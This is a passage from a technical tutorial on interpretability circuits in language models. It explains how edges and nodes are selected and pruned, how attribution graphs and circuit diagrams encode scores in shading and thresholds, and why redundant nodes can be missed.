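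Greedy construction avoids this by working backwards. The analyst starts with only the output, adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into any node selected so far, along with its source node, and repeats until the budget runs out. A final pass removes any node that still lacks a connection. In this example, the analyst chooses Q → O over P → O because it has the higher score, and then adds I → Q. This gives a working circuit with a total score of 0.9, but it misses the route through P, which would have totalled 1.1.

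Connectivity makes a practical difference. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, selected IOI circuits in two versions of GPT-2 small with plain top k and then repeated the selection with a greedy procedure. With EAP-IG scores, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size was 0.87 for one version and 0.60 for the other under top k, and the greedy procedure added 0.81. (The maximum on this scale is about 10.4, because it uses the logarithm of the number of edges.)

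### Pruning an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues apply the cumulative rule first to nodes and then to edges. They sort the nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranked ones that together make up 80 percent of the total. The five-node example from the discussion of influence shows how this works.

| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| e1 | 0.4375 | 59.4% |
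| Error node | 0.375 | 78.1% |
| f2 | 0.25 | 90.6% |
| e2 | 0.1875 | 100% |

The published pseudocode keeps a node only if the running share, including that node, is at or below the threshold. This keeps f1, e1 and the error node, and drops the token e2 and the feature f2, the only one that lowers the output's logit. The pruned diagram would show f1 adding 3 to a logit of 2, with nothing to account for the difference. A reader who has the edge weights can look for such gaps, because a node's incoming edges in the full graph add up to its input.

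A small change in the rule's wording would have kept f2. *DifFRACT*, which adapts the method to image generators, keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for at least 80 percent. That set includes the node that brings the total to the threshold, which here is f2. One node more or less rarely matters in a graph with hundreds of nodes, but neither version of the rule makes an exception for inhibiting features.

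Pruning can sometimes remove token nodes. The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues doesn't exempt them, although it can't be the whole procedure, because it gives output nodes an influence of zero and would therefore delete those nodes. DifFRACT exempts all error nodes but ranks the input nodes together with the features, so an input can disappear. Readers should therefore check the code that produced a graph before drawing a conclusion from a missing token. If a tool does exempt tokens, a token may remain in the graph with no path to the output. In the example, this would happen to e2, because its only path went through f2.

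The second step scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, so a strong edge into an unimportant node gets a low score. For an output node, the pseudocode uses the node's probability instead of its influence. In the full example, with the output's probability set to 1, the edge from e1 to f2 scores 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and the edge from f1 to the output scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The analyst keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98 percent of the total score. Because this step comes after node pruning, it divides each node's input among the surviving sources only, and f1 now appears to supply all of the output's input instead of three quarters.

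With these defaults, Ameisen and colleagues typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. They show the effect of other node thresholds for one acronym-completion prompt. The completeness score here counts every pruned node as an error.

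| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12, so each node removed in this step lowers completeness by about ten times as much. On this prompt, 0.9 looks like a better tradeoff than the default for a reader who can handle 137 nodes, but a single prompt is weak evidence.

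DifFRACT also uses 80 and 98 percent, but its pruning step removes much less, reducing nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and edges by a factor of about 10. Before that step, it merges the copies of each feature at different image positions, which removes most of the nodes, and applies a fixed threshold to individual edges while building the graph.

Researchers often cut the pruned graph down further by hand before publishing it as a diagram. Ameisen and colleagues usually present a small part of the pruned graph, leaving out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that recognise an addition prompt as a maths problem. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these smaller diagrams account for. The pruned graph's completeness score therefore doesn't apply to a smaller diagram made from it.

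### Two ways to grade a selection

For circuits of heads and MLPs, MIB grades a method by two areas on its curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better.

The best way to treat negative edges depends on which of the two areas we measure. We can see this with the list of seven scores by building circuits of every size from 1 to 7, choosing edges once by signed score and once by absolute score, and averaging the results over the seven sizes.

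| Edges kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, signed ranking | 1.43 | 2.07 | 2.43 | 2.64 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| Faithfulness, absolute ranking | 1.43 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.24 |

Signed ranking adds the harmful edges last, so its circuits outperform the full model at every size except the largest. This improves their CPR scores but worsens their CMD scores, because a circuit that performs twice as well as the model isn't behaving like the model. MIB therefore ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

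The effect is large in real models. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, greedy selection reaches a CPR of 5.6. Circuits that always matched the model would score 1, so these circuits must separate the right name from the wrong one far more strongly than the model does. They may be useful for finding the parts that help the model choose the right name, but they leave out parts that work against it, like the "negative" heads in GPT-2 small.

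Absolute ranking can also cause problems in small circuits, because it may add one strong harmful edge before the helpful edges that outweigh it. For one of Elimadi's models, faithfulness on IOI was −1.08 with 32 edges and −0.46 with 64, and only became positive at 128. A negative value means that the circuit did worse than the model with every edge corrupted. Elimadi suggests that harmful edges are the likely cause, but did not test signed ranking. An analyst who wants a circuit small enough to draw may therefore have to choose between one that makes the model look better than it is and one that doesn't work.

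### Getting more out of the same scores

Researchers have worked much more on scoring than on selection. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores unchanged and tried three changes to the selection.

The first change deals with edges whose sign is unstable. Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training examples with replacement ten times and scored every edge on each sample. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1 percent of edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others. For multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the figure was 6.5 percent. They then calculated a confidence interval for each edge,

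mean score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the ten scores) / √10

and dropped the edge unless the whole interval lay on one side of a threshold.

This filter is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation across resamples already estimates the uncertainty in an edge's score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. An edge with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 gets an interval from about 0.008 to 0.032 and passes a threshold of zero, although roughly one resample in six would give it a negative score. More resamples would narrow the interval further without making the sign any more certain.

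The second change, the positive-negative ratio, is a compromise between the two rankings. The analyst fills a set fraction of the circuit with the highest positive scores, and the rest with the largest remaining scores of either sign. In the list of seven, absolute ranking with four edges gives A, B, C and D and a faithfulness of 0.57. With a ratio of 0.75, the analyst takes A, C and E first and then B, which gives a faithfulness of 1.36, slightly closer to 1 but above it. The best ratio varies with the model and task, so Nikankin and colleagues chose it separately for each combination using validation data.

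The third change replaces greedy construction with integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under constraints. Let x be 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other edge. The solver maximises

Σ (score of the edge) · x, summed over all edges

subject to three conditions: the circuit has at most k edges, every node except the input has at least one incoming edge in the circuit, and every node except the output has at least one outgoing edge. In the example with P and Q, the solver would find the route through P that greedy construction missed.

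Nikankin and colleagues compared their chosen combinations with greedy selection on MIB's public test sets. They combined integer programming with the positive-negative ratio for CMD and with resampling for CPR.

| Model and task | CMD: greedy → new | CPR: greedy → new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.0308 → 0.0294 | 2.49 → 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.0374 → 0.0370 | 2.27 → 2.51 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 0.0658 → 0.0760 | 5.62 → 5.45 |
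| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.1846 → 0.1820 | 1.06 → 1.09 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 0.0880 → 0.0907 | 1.88 → 1.91 |
| Gemma-2 2B, ARC-Easy | 0.0458 → 0.0451 | 1.91 → 1.89 |

The new methods do better in four of six comparisons on each measure, mostly by small margins. The only improvement of more than 5 percent is in CPR for Qwen on IOI. The largest change in CMD is for Gemma on IOI, where the new methods do about 15 percent worse.

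The validation results suggest that resampling was responsible for most of the improvement in CPR. On its own, it beat greedy selection in all six cases, while integer programming alone did so in two. But resampling can make CMD much worse. For Qwen on IOI, it raised the distance from 0.025 to 0.285, possibly because the filter removes many weak edges that the circuit needs to behave like the full model.

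Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy construction did, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that EAP-IG scores differ from the edges' true importance. The total score may also be a poor objective, because it ignores redundancy and cooperation between edges. Integer programming also becomes slow as the number of edges grows, so greedy construction remains a sensible default.

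### Learning which parts to keep

An alternative is to let the parts compete during the selection. The analyst gives each one an adjustable mask m between 0 and 1, which mixes its clean and corrupted activations:

activation = m · clean + (1 − m) · corrupted

Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed. One term in the training loss keeps the output close to the original model's, and another penalises the number of parts with non-zero masks. If either of two redundant heads is enough, the penalty favours keeping just one, whereas scoring heads one at a time would miss both.

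It is unclear whether a part with a mask of 0.4 is in the circuit, so the method needs masks that end up at 0 or 1. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) draw a random number s between 0 and 1 for each mask, from a distribution that training can shift up or down. They stretch s to a slightly wider range and clip the result to between 0 and 1. With a range from −0.1 to 1.1, for example, s = 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is clipped to 0, s = 0.95 becomes 1.04 and is clipped to 1, and s = 0.5 stays at 0.5. The masks are then often exactly 0 or 1 during training, but still have useful gradients. After training, the analyst keeps each part whose mask is more likely than not to be non-zero.

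Haider and colleagues put masks on nodes of several sizes at once, from whole layers down to single neurons. If training switches off a large node, everything inside it is switched off too. Masking nodes instead of edges keeps the problem manageable, since they count 2.3 million possible connections between the neurons of just the first two MLPs in GPT-2. They report that IOI requires every MLP block, while Greater-Than works without most of them. They also report that many neurons inside "important" MLPs are irrelevant. The score of a dark MLP in a coarse diagram may therefore come from a small fraction of its neurons.

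Training masks takes far longer than computing attribution scores. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) combine the two methods in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They use EAP with a generous threshold to discard edges that are clearly unimportant, then train masks only on the rest. They compared the hybrid with each method alone on IOI in GPT-2 small, removing about 94 percent of edges each time and measuring accuracy as agreement with the circuit that researchers found by hand.

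| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Learned edge masks (Edge Pruning) | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid recovers most of the advantage of learned masks in 46 percent less time, although it still takes about 400 times as long as EAP. The choice between the hybrid and EAP also affects the explanation a reader would get, because EAP at this size lost some of the heads that stop the name movers from copying the repeated name. These heads are central to the mechanism, but they work together with others and get low individual scores. The hybrid kept four of them because its first step was lenient and its second judged the remaining edges jointly.

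This comparison covers one task in one small model, and Gu and colleagues used plain EAP rather than the more reliable EAP-IG. Learned masks select a set of parts without estimating each part's effect, so an analyst who wants to shade the circuit still has to score its nodes separately.

### Selecting by position

Most of these methods treat an edge as one object across the whole prompt. A circuit that includes the edge from one head to another includes it at every token, even if the edge matters at only one. Adding up scores over positions before selecting also distorts the ranking. Opposite effects cancel, as they do for features, and small effects at many tokens can outweigh a large one. An edge that scores 2 at one token and 0 at another ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both, although the first has the strongest effect at any one token.

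Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both distortions for IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges with a method that lets effects at different positions cancel and again with one that doesn't, then compared the top 1 percent of each ranking. The two lists differed in 17.1 percent of their edges. Rankings by the same method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9 percent, so noise explains little of the gap. The corresponding figures for the bias towards edges with many small effects were 17.5 and 3.6 percent.

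Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores every edge separately at each position. It also scores edges that run between positions through attention, by replacing one query, key or value with its patched version, recomputing the head's output, and multiplying the change in output by the gradient. On Greater-Than, circuits selected this way had orders of magnitude fewer edges than position-agnostic circuits and were about as faithful. Part of that difference comes from the comparison itself, because a position-agnostic circuit must include each edge at every token, so an edge that is useful at only one position in a 12-token prompt is counted 12 times.

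For prompts that don't share a template, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both fall into the span "Subject", even though they have different numbers of tokens. The analyst sums an edge's scores within each span, then averages the sums over the examples. A language model can write the schema and label the prompts, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas. Opposite effects can still cancel within a span, especially if the span is long.

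### When the cutoff decides the result

Researchers sometimes compare circuits by size, reasoning that a smaller circuit means a simpler mechanism. They usually choose a level of faithfulness and find the smallest circuit that reaches it. Elimadi's September 2026 study shows how much the result of the comparison can depend on that level.

Elimadi trained two models further from the same GPT-2 small checkpoint, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, in which an attack alters the token embeddings to increase the model's loss and the model learns to withstand it. Both models solved more than 99 percent of the IOI prompts. Elimadi scored their edges with EAP-IG, built circuits from the top k edges by absolute score, and recorded the first circuit size on a fixed grid that reached each level of faithfulness.

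| Faithfulness required | Ordinary training: edges | Adversarial training: edges |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70 percent, the model with ordinary training appears to have the simpler circuit. At 80 and 85 percent there is no difference, and at 95 percent the ordinary model's circuit is eight times as large as the adversarially trained model's. Elimadi counts a circuit as faithful only if it reaches 85 percent, and so concludes that adversarial training never makes the circuit larger. With a minimum of 70 percent, the same data would have supported a more mixed conclusion.

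The underlying faithfulness values show why the sizes jump so much.

| Edges | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

For the model with ordinary training, faithfulness rises by only 0.04 between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. Where a curve is this flat, a tiny change in faithfulness can double or halve the reported circuit size, and faithfulness also varies with the details of the ablation. The other model's curve passes 95 percent at 2,000 edges but falls to 92 percent at 4,000. If we required faithfulness to stay above 95 percent at all larger sizes, its circuit would have 8,000 edges, and the eightfold difference in circuit size would shrink to twofold.

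The direction of the result at high cutoffs seems reliable for this task. All four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's robustness checks reached 90 percent with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95 percent with 2,000. A second pair of models, trained on different text, showed the same pattern: one needed 8,000 edges to reach 95 percent and the other needed 2,000. All of these models are versions of GPT-2 small, and IOI is the only task on which they performed equally well.

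## Turning scores into shading and reading it back

After selection, the analyst draws the remaining nodes and edges, and plotting code turns each score into a colour, a line width or a size. To read the scores from the diagram, a reader needs to know what each mark encodes and what range of scores the colours cover. These conventions differ between papers, and sometimes between figures in the same paper.

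### What the marks encode

In the full diagrams of Marks and colleagues, darker nodes have stronger effects on the metric. Blue nodes and edges help the model get the right answer, and red ones push it towards the wrong answer. Rectangles are features and triangles are error nodes. A dark red rectangle is a feature that strongly pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and a dark blue triangle is a large helpful contribution that nobody has been able to label.

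A blue node is "helpful" only in the sense that it improves the metric on the data at hand, so an engineer might still want to delete it. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A feature for female pronouns helps on that data. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the classifier's circuit irrelevant to profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy from 61.9 to 88.5 percent on data where gender no longer predicted profession.

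Marks and colleagues also draw summary diagrams that group similar nodes. Squares show the number of features in a group, triangles show the number of error nodes, and the shading shows the sum of their effects. So a shade that would mean one strong node in a full diagram can mean many weak nodes in a summary.

The table compares these conventions with the ones that Ameisen and colleagues use.

| Figure | Mark | Meaning |
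|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, full circuit | darkness | size of the node's effect on the metric |
| | blue / red | helps / hurts on the task |
| Marks and colleagues, summary | darkness | sum of the effects in the group |
| Marks and colleagues, example texts | blue / red | the feature is active on this token / promotes this token |
| Ameisen and colleagues, simplified graph | box / arrow | group of features / direct effect of one group on another |
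| Ameisen and colleagues, connection strengths | green / purple | positive / negative |
| Ameisen and colleagues, effects on number tokens | red / blue | makes the token more / less likely |

Red is the most confusing colour here. In a sparse feature circuit it indicates a harmful node, but in the example texts on the project page of Marks and colleagues it highlights the tokens that a feature promotes. It also indicates promotion in the number plots of Ameisen and colleagues.

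The meaning of line width also varies. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) draws circuits for an image model and makes an edge thicker if its two neurons are more strongly connected according to a "Neuron Sensitivity Score". In a sparse feature circuit, an edge's colour represents an effect on the metric, so a dark line there supports a different conclusion from a thick line in *Granular Concept Circuits*.

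### The circuit-tracer interface

In the interface of Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer, a node's influence determines whether it appears. Users set the share of total influence to retain, and they can adjust the filtering while viewing the graph. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the interface, a graph's file can include a default threshold, which the site compares with the nodes' influence values. Users can also change the pruning settings when they generate a graph. Two people can therefore see different numbers of nodes for the same prompt and model.

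A visible node has passed the threshold, but its influence could be 0.7 or 0.01. Unless a legend explains how a mark represents influence, a reader should look up the value in the graph's data rather than guess it from the node's appearance.

Clicking on a node opens a list of the nodes that most affect it and the nodes it most affects. A node's position in this list doesn't show how much it influences the model's output. Suppose a token supplies 60 percent of the input to a feature whose influence on the output is 0.01. The token would be at the top of that feature's list, but this route adds only 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 to the token's influence on the output.

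A separate pane shows a smaller graph of the nodes the user has pinned, with weighted edges between them. Users can merge these nodes into supernodes and label them. The pane therefore reflects the user's judgement as well as the scores, and a node may be missing because nobody pinned it. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes these subgraphs as hypotheses that the user should test. The circuit-tracer interface stores the pinned nodes and supernodes in the page's URL, so a user can publish the link for others to inspect the same selection.

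Ameisen and colleagues sometimes label a simplified graph with experimental results. They suppress one group of features and show every other group's activation as a fraction of its original value. A value near zero means that the group depended heavily on the suppressed one, but that group could still be among the most important in the unmodified model.

### Shading in example texts

Feature circuits often come with passages of text in which highlighted words are shaded by how active a feature is, not by how much it matters to the output. Marks and colleagues use darker blue for higher activation in the texts they showed to human raters, and this shading is easy to confuse with the blue in their circuit diagrams.

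Activation and importance can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose feature A has an activation of 8 and the metric changes by 0.01 per unit of activation, while feature B has an activation of 0.5 and the metric changes by 2 per unit. Setting A to zero changes the metric by 0.08, and setting B to zero changes it by 1. On a shared activation scale, A's text would be dark and B's would be pale. In the circuit, B would be dark, and A would be missing if the node threshold were 0.1.

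The highlighted passages also usually come from a large text dataset, not from the prompt being studied. The most informative passages tend to be those where the feature is most active, but its activation on the prompt may be much weaker and have a different meaning. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". A reader who relied on the darkest highlights would conclude that this feature has nothing to do with basketball players.

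Marks and colleagues' rating exercise gives some evidence about how people read highlighted text. The raters saw the tokens on which a feature was most active, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the feature was ablated, and a series of shaded passages. They then described the feature. A common mistake was to describe the topic of the passages, such as politics, and overlook a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. A rater who did this with an agreement circuit would miss the property that matters most. Marks and colleagues suggest that different instructions might help, but they didn't test this. The exercise also used shaded text rather than circuit diagrams, so it isn't evidence of how accurately people judge a node's importance from its colour.

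### Reading the relative-clause circuit

After the prompt "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although the plural noun "managers" is closer. To explain how Pythia-70M handles this, Marks and colleagues drew a circuit with a node threshold of 0.1 and an edge threshold of 0.01. They chose a high node threshold to get few enough nodes to annotate by hand, and ended up with 86. Some of these may be the same feature at different token positions.

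The metric gives the threshold a concrete meaning. If it is a difference in log probability, as in Marks and colleagues' description of the method, patching a node with a score of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the wrong verb against the right one by e^0.1, or about 1.11. A score of 2 would multiply them by about 7.4. (Their table of example prompts writes the metric with plain probabilities. On that reading, 0.1 would be a change of ten percentage points in the difference between the two verbs.)

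We can read the diagram in the order of the prompt:

1. At "athlete", features detect whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. At "that", other features detect the start of the relative clause.
3. At "like", the last token of the clause, attention brings in the information about the subject's number.
4. Features that favour a singular or plural verb then raise the probability of the matching form.

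Marks and colleagues identify two pathways. In one, embedding and MLP features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs in general. The other starts the same way but uses the features that detect the clause boundary to move the number to the end of the clause. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shares over 85 percent of its features with this circuit, which suggests that the model treats the two constructions in much the same way.

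The diagram supports the claim that these nodes affect the choice of verb and that the two pathways contribute to it. The scores come from the full model, so they don't depend on whether the 86 nodes could produce that choice alone. Marks and colleagues also found that ablating only a few nodes from their feature circuits eliminated the model's performance on these tasks.

But the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so the diagram doesn't show that the model chooses its verbs by these two pathways alone. If the right verb's logit leads by 5 in the full model and by 1 with every node ablated, it leads by only 1 + 0.21 × 4 = 1.84 in the circuit. Most of the improvement over the fully ablated model depends on something outside the diagram, which could be many nodes just below the threshold, another pathway made of such nodes, or nodes without which the visible ones don't work properly.

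A faithfulness of 0.21 is surprisingly low, since Marks and colleagues report that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the model's performance on agreement. Their finding summarises four constructions, and agreement across a relative clause may be harder than the average. Whatever the reason, the general finding doesn't apply to this diagram.

The 0.21 also provides little evidence about the embedding features that begin both pathways. Those features come before layer 2, where Marks and colleagues started when they measured faithfulness on held-out prompts. They started there because early nodes tend to respond to specific words that may not occur in new prompts.

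The shading shows none of this. If an analyst added hundreds of weaker nodes and raised the faithfulness to 0.9, the original 86 would keep their scores and, if the colour scale stayed the same, their shades.

### The range of the colour scale

The rule "darker means stronger" specifies only the order of the shades. To draw the nodes, the plotting code must also assign a score to the darkest shade, often the largest score in the figure. The Python package shapiq, which computes how a model's inputs interact to produce its output, can draw these interactions as a graph. By default, it scales them to the smallest and largest values in the plot, but the user can set a fixed range instead.

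Scaling each figure to its own largest score can make a weak circuit look like a strong one. The two circuits below have the same three types of node, but one circuit's effects are ten times as large as the other's.

| Node | Strong circuit | Weak circuit | Shade if each figure uses its own maximum | Weak circuit on the strong circuit's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number | 2.0 | 0.20 | 100% in both | 10% |
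| Clause boundary | 1.0 | 0.10 | 50% in both | 5% |
| Verb form | 0.4 | 0.04 | 20% in both | 2% |

With separate scales, the two figures are identical. With a shared scale, the weak circuit almost disappears, which fairly shows how much the nodes matter in each case. Separate scales are fine for comparing nodes within one circuit, as long as the figures aren't shown side by side.

Different thresholds cause a similar problem. Marks and colleagues used a node threshold of 0.1 for agreement across a relative clause, 0.2 for simple agreement and 0.4 for continuing a number sequence. A node with an effect of 0.3 would appear in both agreement diagrams but not in the number-sequence diagram. For a circuit that predicts the word "to", they lowered the edge threshold to 0.001, a tenth of its value in the relative-clause diagram, which lets that diagram include much weaker connections.

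Influence in an attribution graph always lies between 0 and 1, so an analyst can use the same shading scale for every graph. But influence measures a node's share of the paths to the output, not the size of its effect. Two features with an influence of 0.5 would get the same shade even if the output's logit were 20 in one feature's graph and 2 in the other's.

A single very large score causes another difficulty. Suppose four nodes have effects of 12, 2, 1 and 0.5. The table shows their shades on three scales.

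| Effect | Scaled to the maximum | Clipped at 2 | Logarithmic, starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 17% | 100% | 63% |
| 1 | 8% | 50% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 25% | 34% |

On the first scale, the three smaller nodes are so pale that a reader can hardly tell them apart. Clipping gives every score above 2 the darkest shade, which separates the smaller nodes but hides that the first node has six times the effect of the second. Printing each clipped node's value next to it solves most of this problem. A logarithmic scale keeps all four nodes distinct, but equal steps in darkness then represent equal ratios, so a reader who expects half the darkness to mean half the effect will overestimate the weak nodes.

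Signed scores need a scale with zero in the middle. Suppose the effects in a circuit run from −0.5 to +2, and the code spreads a palette from red through white to blue evenly over that range. White then stands for +0.75, and a node with a helpful effect of +0.5 appears slightly red. If the code scales the positive and negative scores separately, the colours show the right sign, but −0.5 looks as dark as +2. Running the scale from −2 to +2 avoids both problems.

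### Groups of nodes

A group's shade depends on how the analyst combines its members' scores. If a summary diagram uses sums, twenty nodes with an effect of 0.1 each get the same shade as one node with an effect of 2. Marks and colleagues print the number of nodes on the group, so the reader can tell these cases apart. In a group of twenty nodes with a total of 2, a typical member is close to the threshold and probably does little alone.

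The shading also depends on how the analyst groups the nodes. Splitting the twenty nodes into four groups of five would produce four pale boxes with a total of 0.5 each, although the model is the same. If each node had an effect of 0.09, a threshold of 0.1 would remove all twenty before they were grouped, even though their effects add up to 1.8.

Summing also counts some effects more than once, because indirect effects include effects through later nodes. If three features form a chain, each passing the same information to the next, patching any one of them might change the metric by 1. Their scores would sum to 3, although patching all three together would still change the metric by only 1. Groups that span several layers are the most likely to look too dark for this reason. To find a group's effect, an analyst can patch all its members at once and shade the group by the measured change.

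Scores with opposite signs can cancel, making a group look less important than its members. A group with one member at +1.5 and another at −1.4 has a total of 0.1 and looks almost irrelevant. The mean, 0.05, has the same problem. The sum of absolute values, 2.9, shows that the group contains strong nodes but not whether they help or hurt. Drawing helpful and harmful members as separate groups shows both.

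Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this when they choose supernodes. They generally want the members to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed, so the boxes in their simplified graphs depend partly on judgement.

Their formula for an edge between two supernodes treats the two ends differently. For each feature in the target group, it adds up the edges from all features in the source group. It then takes a weighted average over the target features, where the weight, called "frac_external", is apparently the share of a feature's input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose one target feature has a weight of 1 and receives 0.3 and 0.1 from two source features, and another has a weight of 0.5 and receives a total of 0.1. The edge between the groups is

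(1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.3

Adding source features with positive edges strengthens the arrow between two groups, while adding target features like the existing ones leaves it unchanged. If the edges keep their signs, source features with opposite effects can cancel out, so the arrow may disappear even when the groups are closely connected.

Groups drawn as boxes of equal size can contain very different numbers of features, and this can affect the experiments too. In their acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues have one feature in the "say _A" group and six in groups such as "say D_". Multiplying the activation of "say _A" by −1 barely changed the output, and they saw an effect only when they multiplied it by −5. They attribute this partly to the group's size and partly to its acting on the output through another group.

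Averaging over prompts can mislead in a similar way when the prompts rely on different mechanisms. Marks and colleagues clustered texts by the model's activations, gradients or both. Their circuit for one cluster, in which the next word is "to", has one mechanism for phrases such as "excited to" and another for phrases with an object in between, such as "asked us to". Suppose 80 percent of the prompts are of the first kind, and each mechanism has an effect of 1 on its own kind of prompt and 0 on the other. The average effects are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first mechanism looks four times as strong, although both are equally strong where they apply. The second mechanism would be missing at the node threshold of 0.25 that Marks and colleagues used for this circuit. A separate diagram for each kind of prompt would show both mechanisms at full strength.

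### What a caption must state

A reader can recover the scores from a shaded circuit only if the caption names the score, the metric, the replacement value, the colour scale and the thresholds. It should also give the circuit's faithfulness, since no mark in the diagram shows it. For the relative-clause circuit, a sufficient caption might read as follows (the top of the scale and the number of prompts are invented):

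> This figure shows the circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M. The metric is the log probability of the wrong verb form minus that of the right one. A node's shade shows the estimated change in the metric when the node takes its value from a prompt whose subject has the other number, averaged over 200 prompts. The shading scale is linear from 0 to 2, with no clipping, and is the same in all figures. Blue nodes help the model favor the right verb form, and red nodes hurt. Rectangles are features and triangles are error nodes, each at one token position. The figure shows 86 nodes and omits nodes with effects below 0.1 and edges with effects below 0.01, both in absolute value. The circuit's faithfulness on held-out prompts, measured from layer 2, is 0.21.

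The caption of a summary diagram should also give the number of nodes in each group, the reason for grouping them, and whether the shade is a sum, a mean or the result of patching the whole group. For an attribution graph, the caption should give the prompt and the chosen output tokens instead of the patch input, and add the completeness and replacement scores. If an analyst selected the visible nodes by hand, the caption should state this and link to the full graph.

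## Why a pale or missing node can still matter

Even with a complete caption, a reader can't tell whether the model could work without a pale node. Most scores measure the effect of changing one node while the others respond as usual, so they can be misleading when the output depends on a combination of nodes. Attribution graphs avoid part of this problem but leave out some causes.

### Redundant and cooperating nodes

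Two nodes can each score zero even though the output depends entirely on the pair. For example, suppose nodes a and b are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the patch input, and the output is max(a, b), so either node is enough. Patching only a into the clean run gives max(0, 1) = 1, so the output doesn't change, and the same is true for b. Patching both gives 0, a change of −1.

Now suppose the output is a × b. Patching either node alone changes the output by −1, and so does patching both. The two scores add up to −2, twice the joint effect.

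If we restore clean values in the run on the patch input instead, the product becomes the case that single scores miss.

| Output | Clean run: patch one | Clean run: patch both | Patch run: restore one | Patch run: restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| a × b | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| a + b | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |

Only for the sum do the single scores add up to the joint effect in both directions.

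Philosophers call the first case overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and wouldn't happen without it. If two stones hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, the breakage depends on neither stone. Activation patching applies the same test to a node, so it misses redundant nodes even with plenty of data and exact measurements of every effect.

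One remedy is to patch nodes in combination. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, which make 12,090 pairs, so testing every pair is feasible. But testing pairs won't detect a job that three heads can each do alone, and testing every subset would take about 10⁴⁷ runs.

### Using both directions to sort the edges

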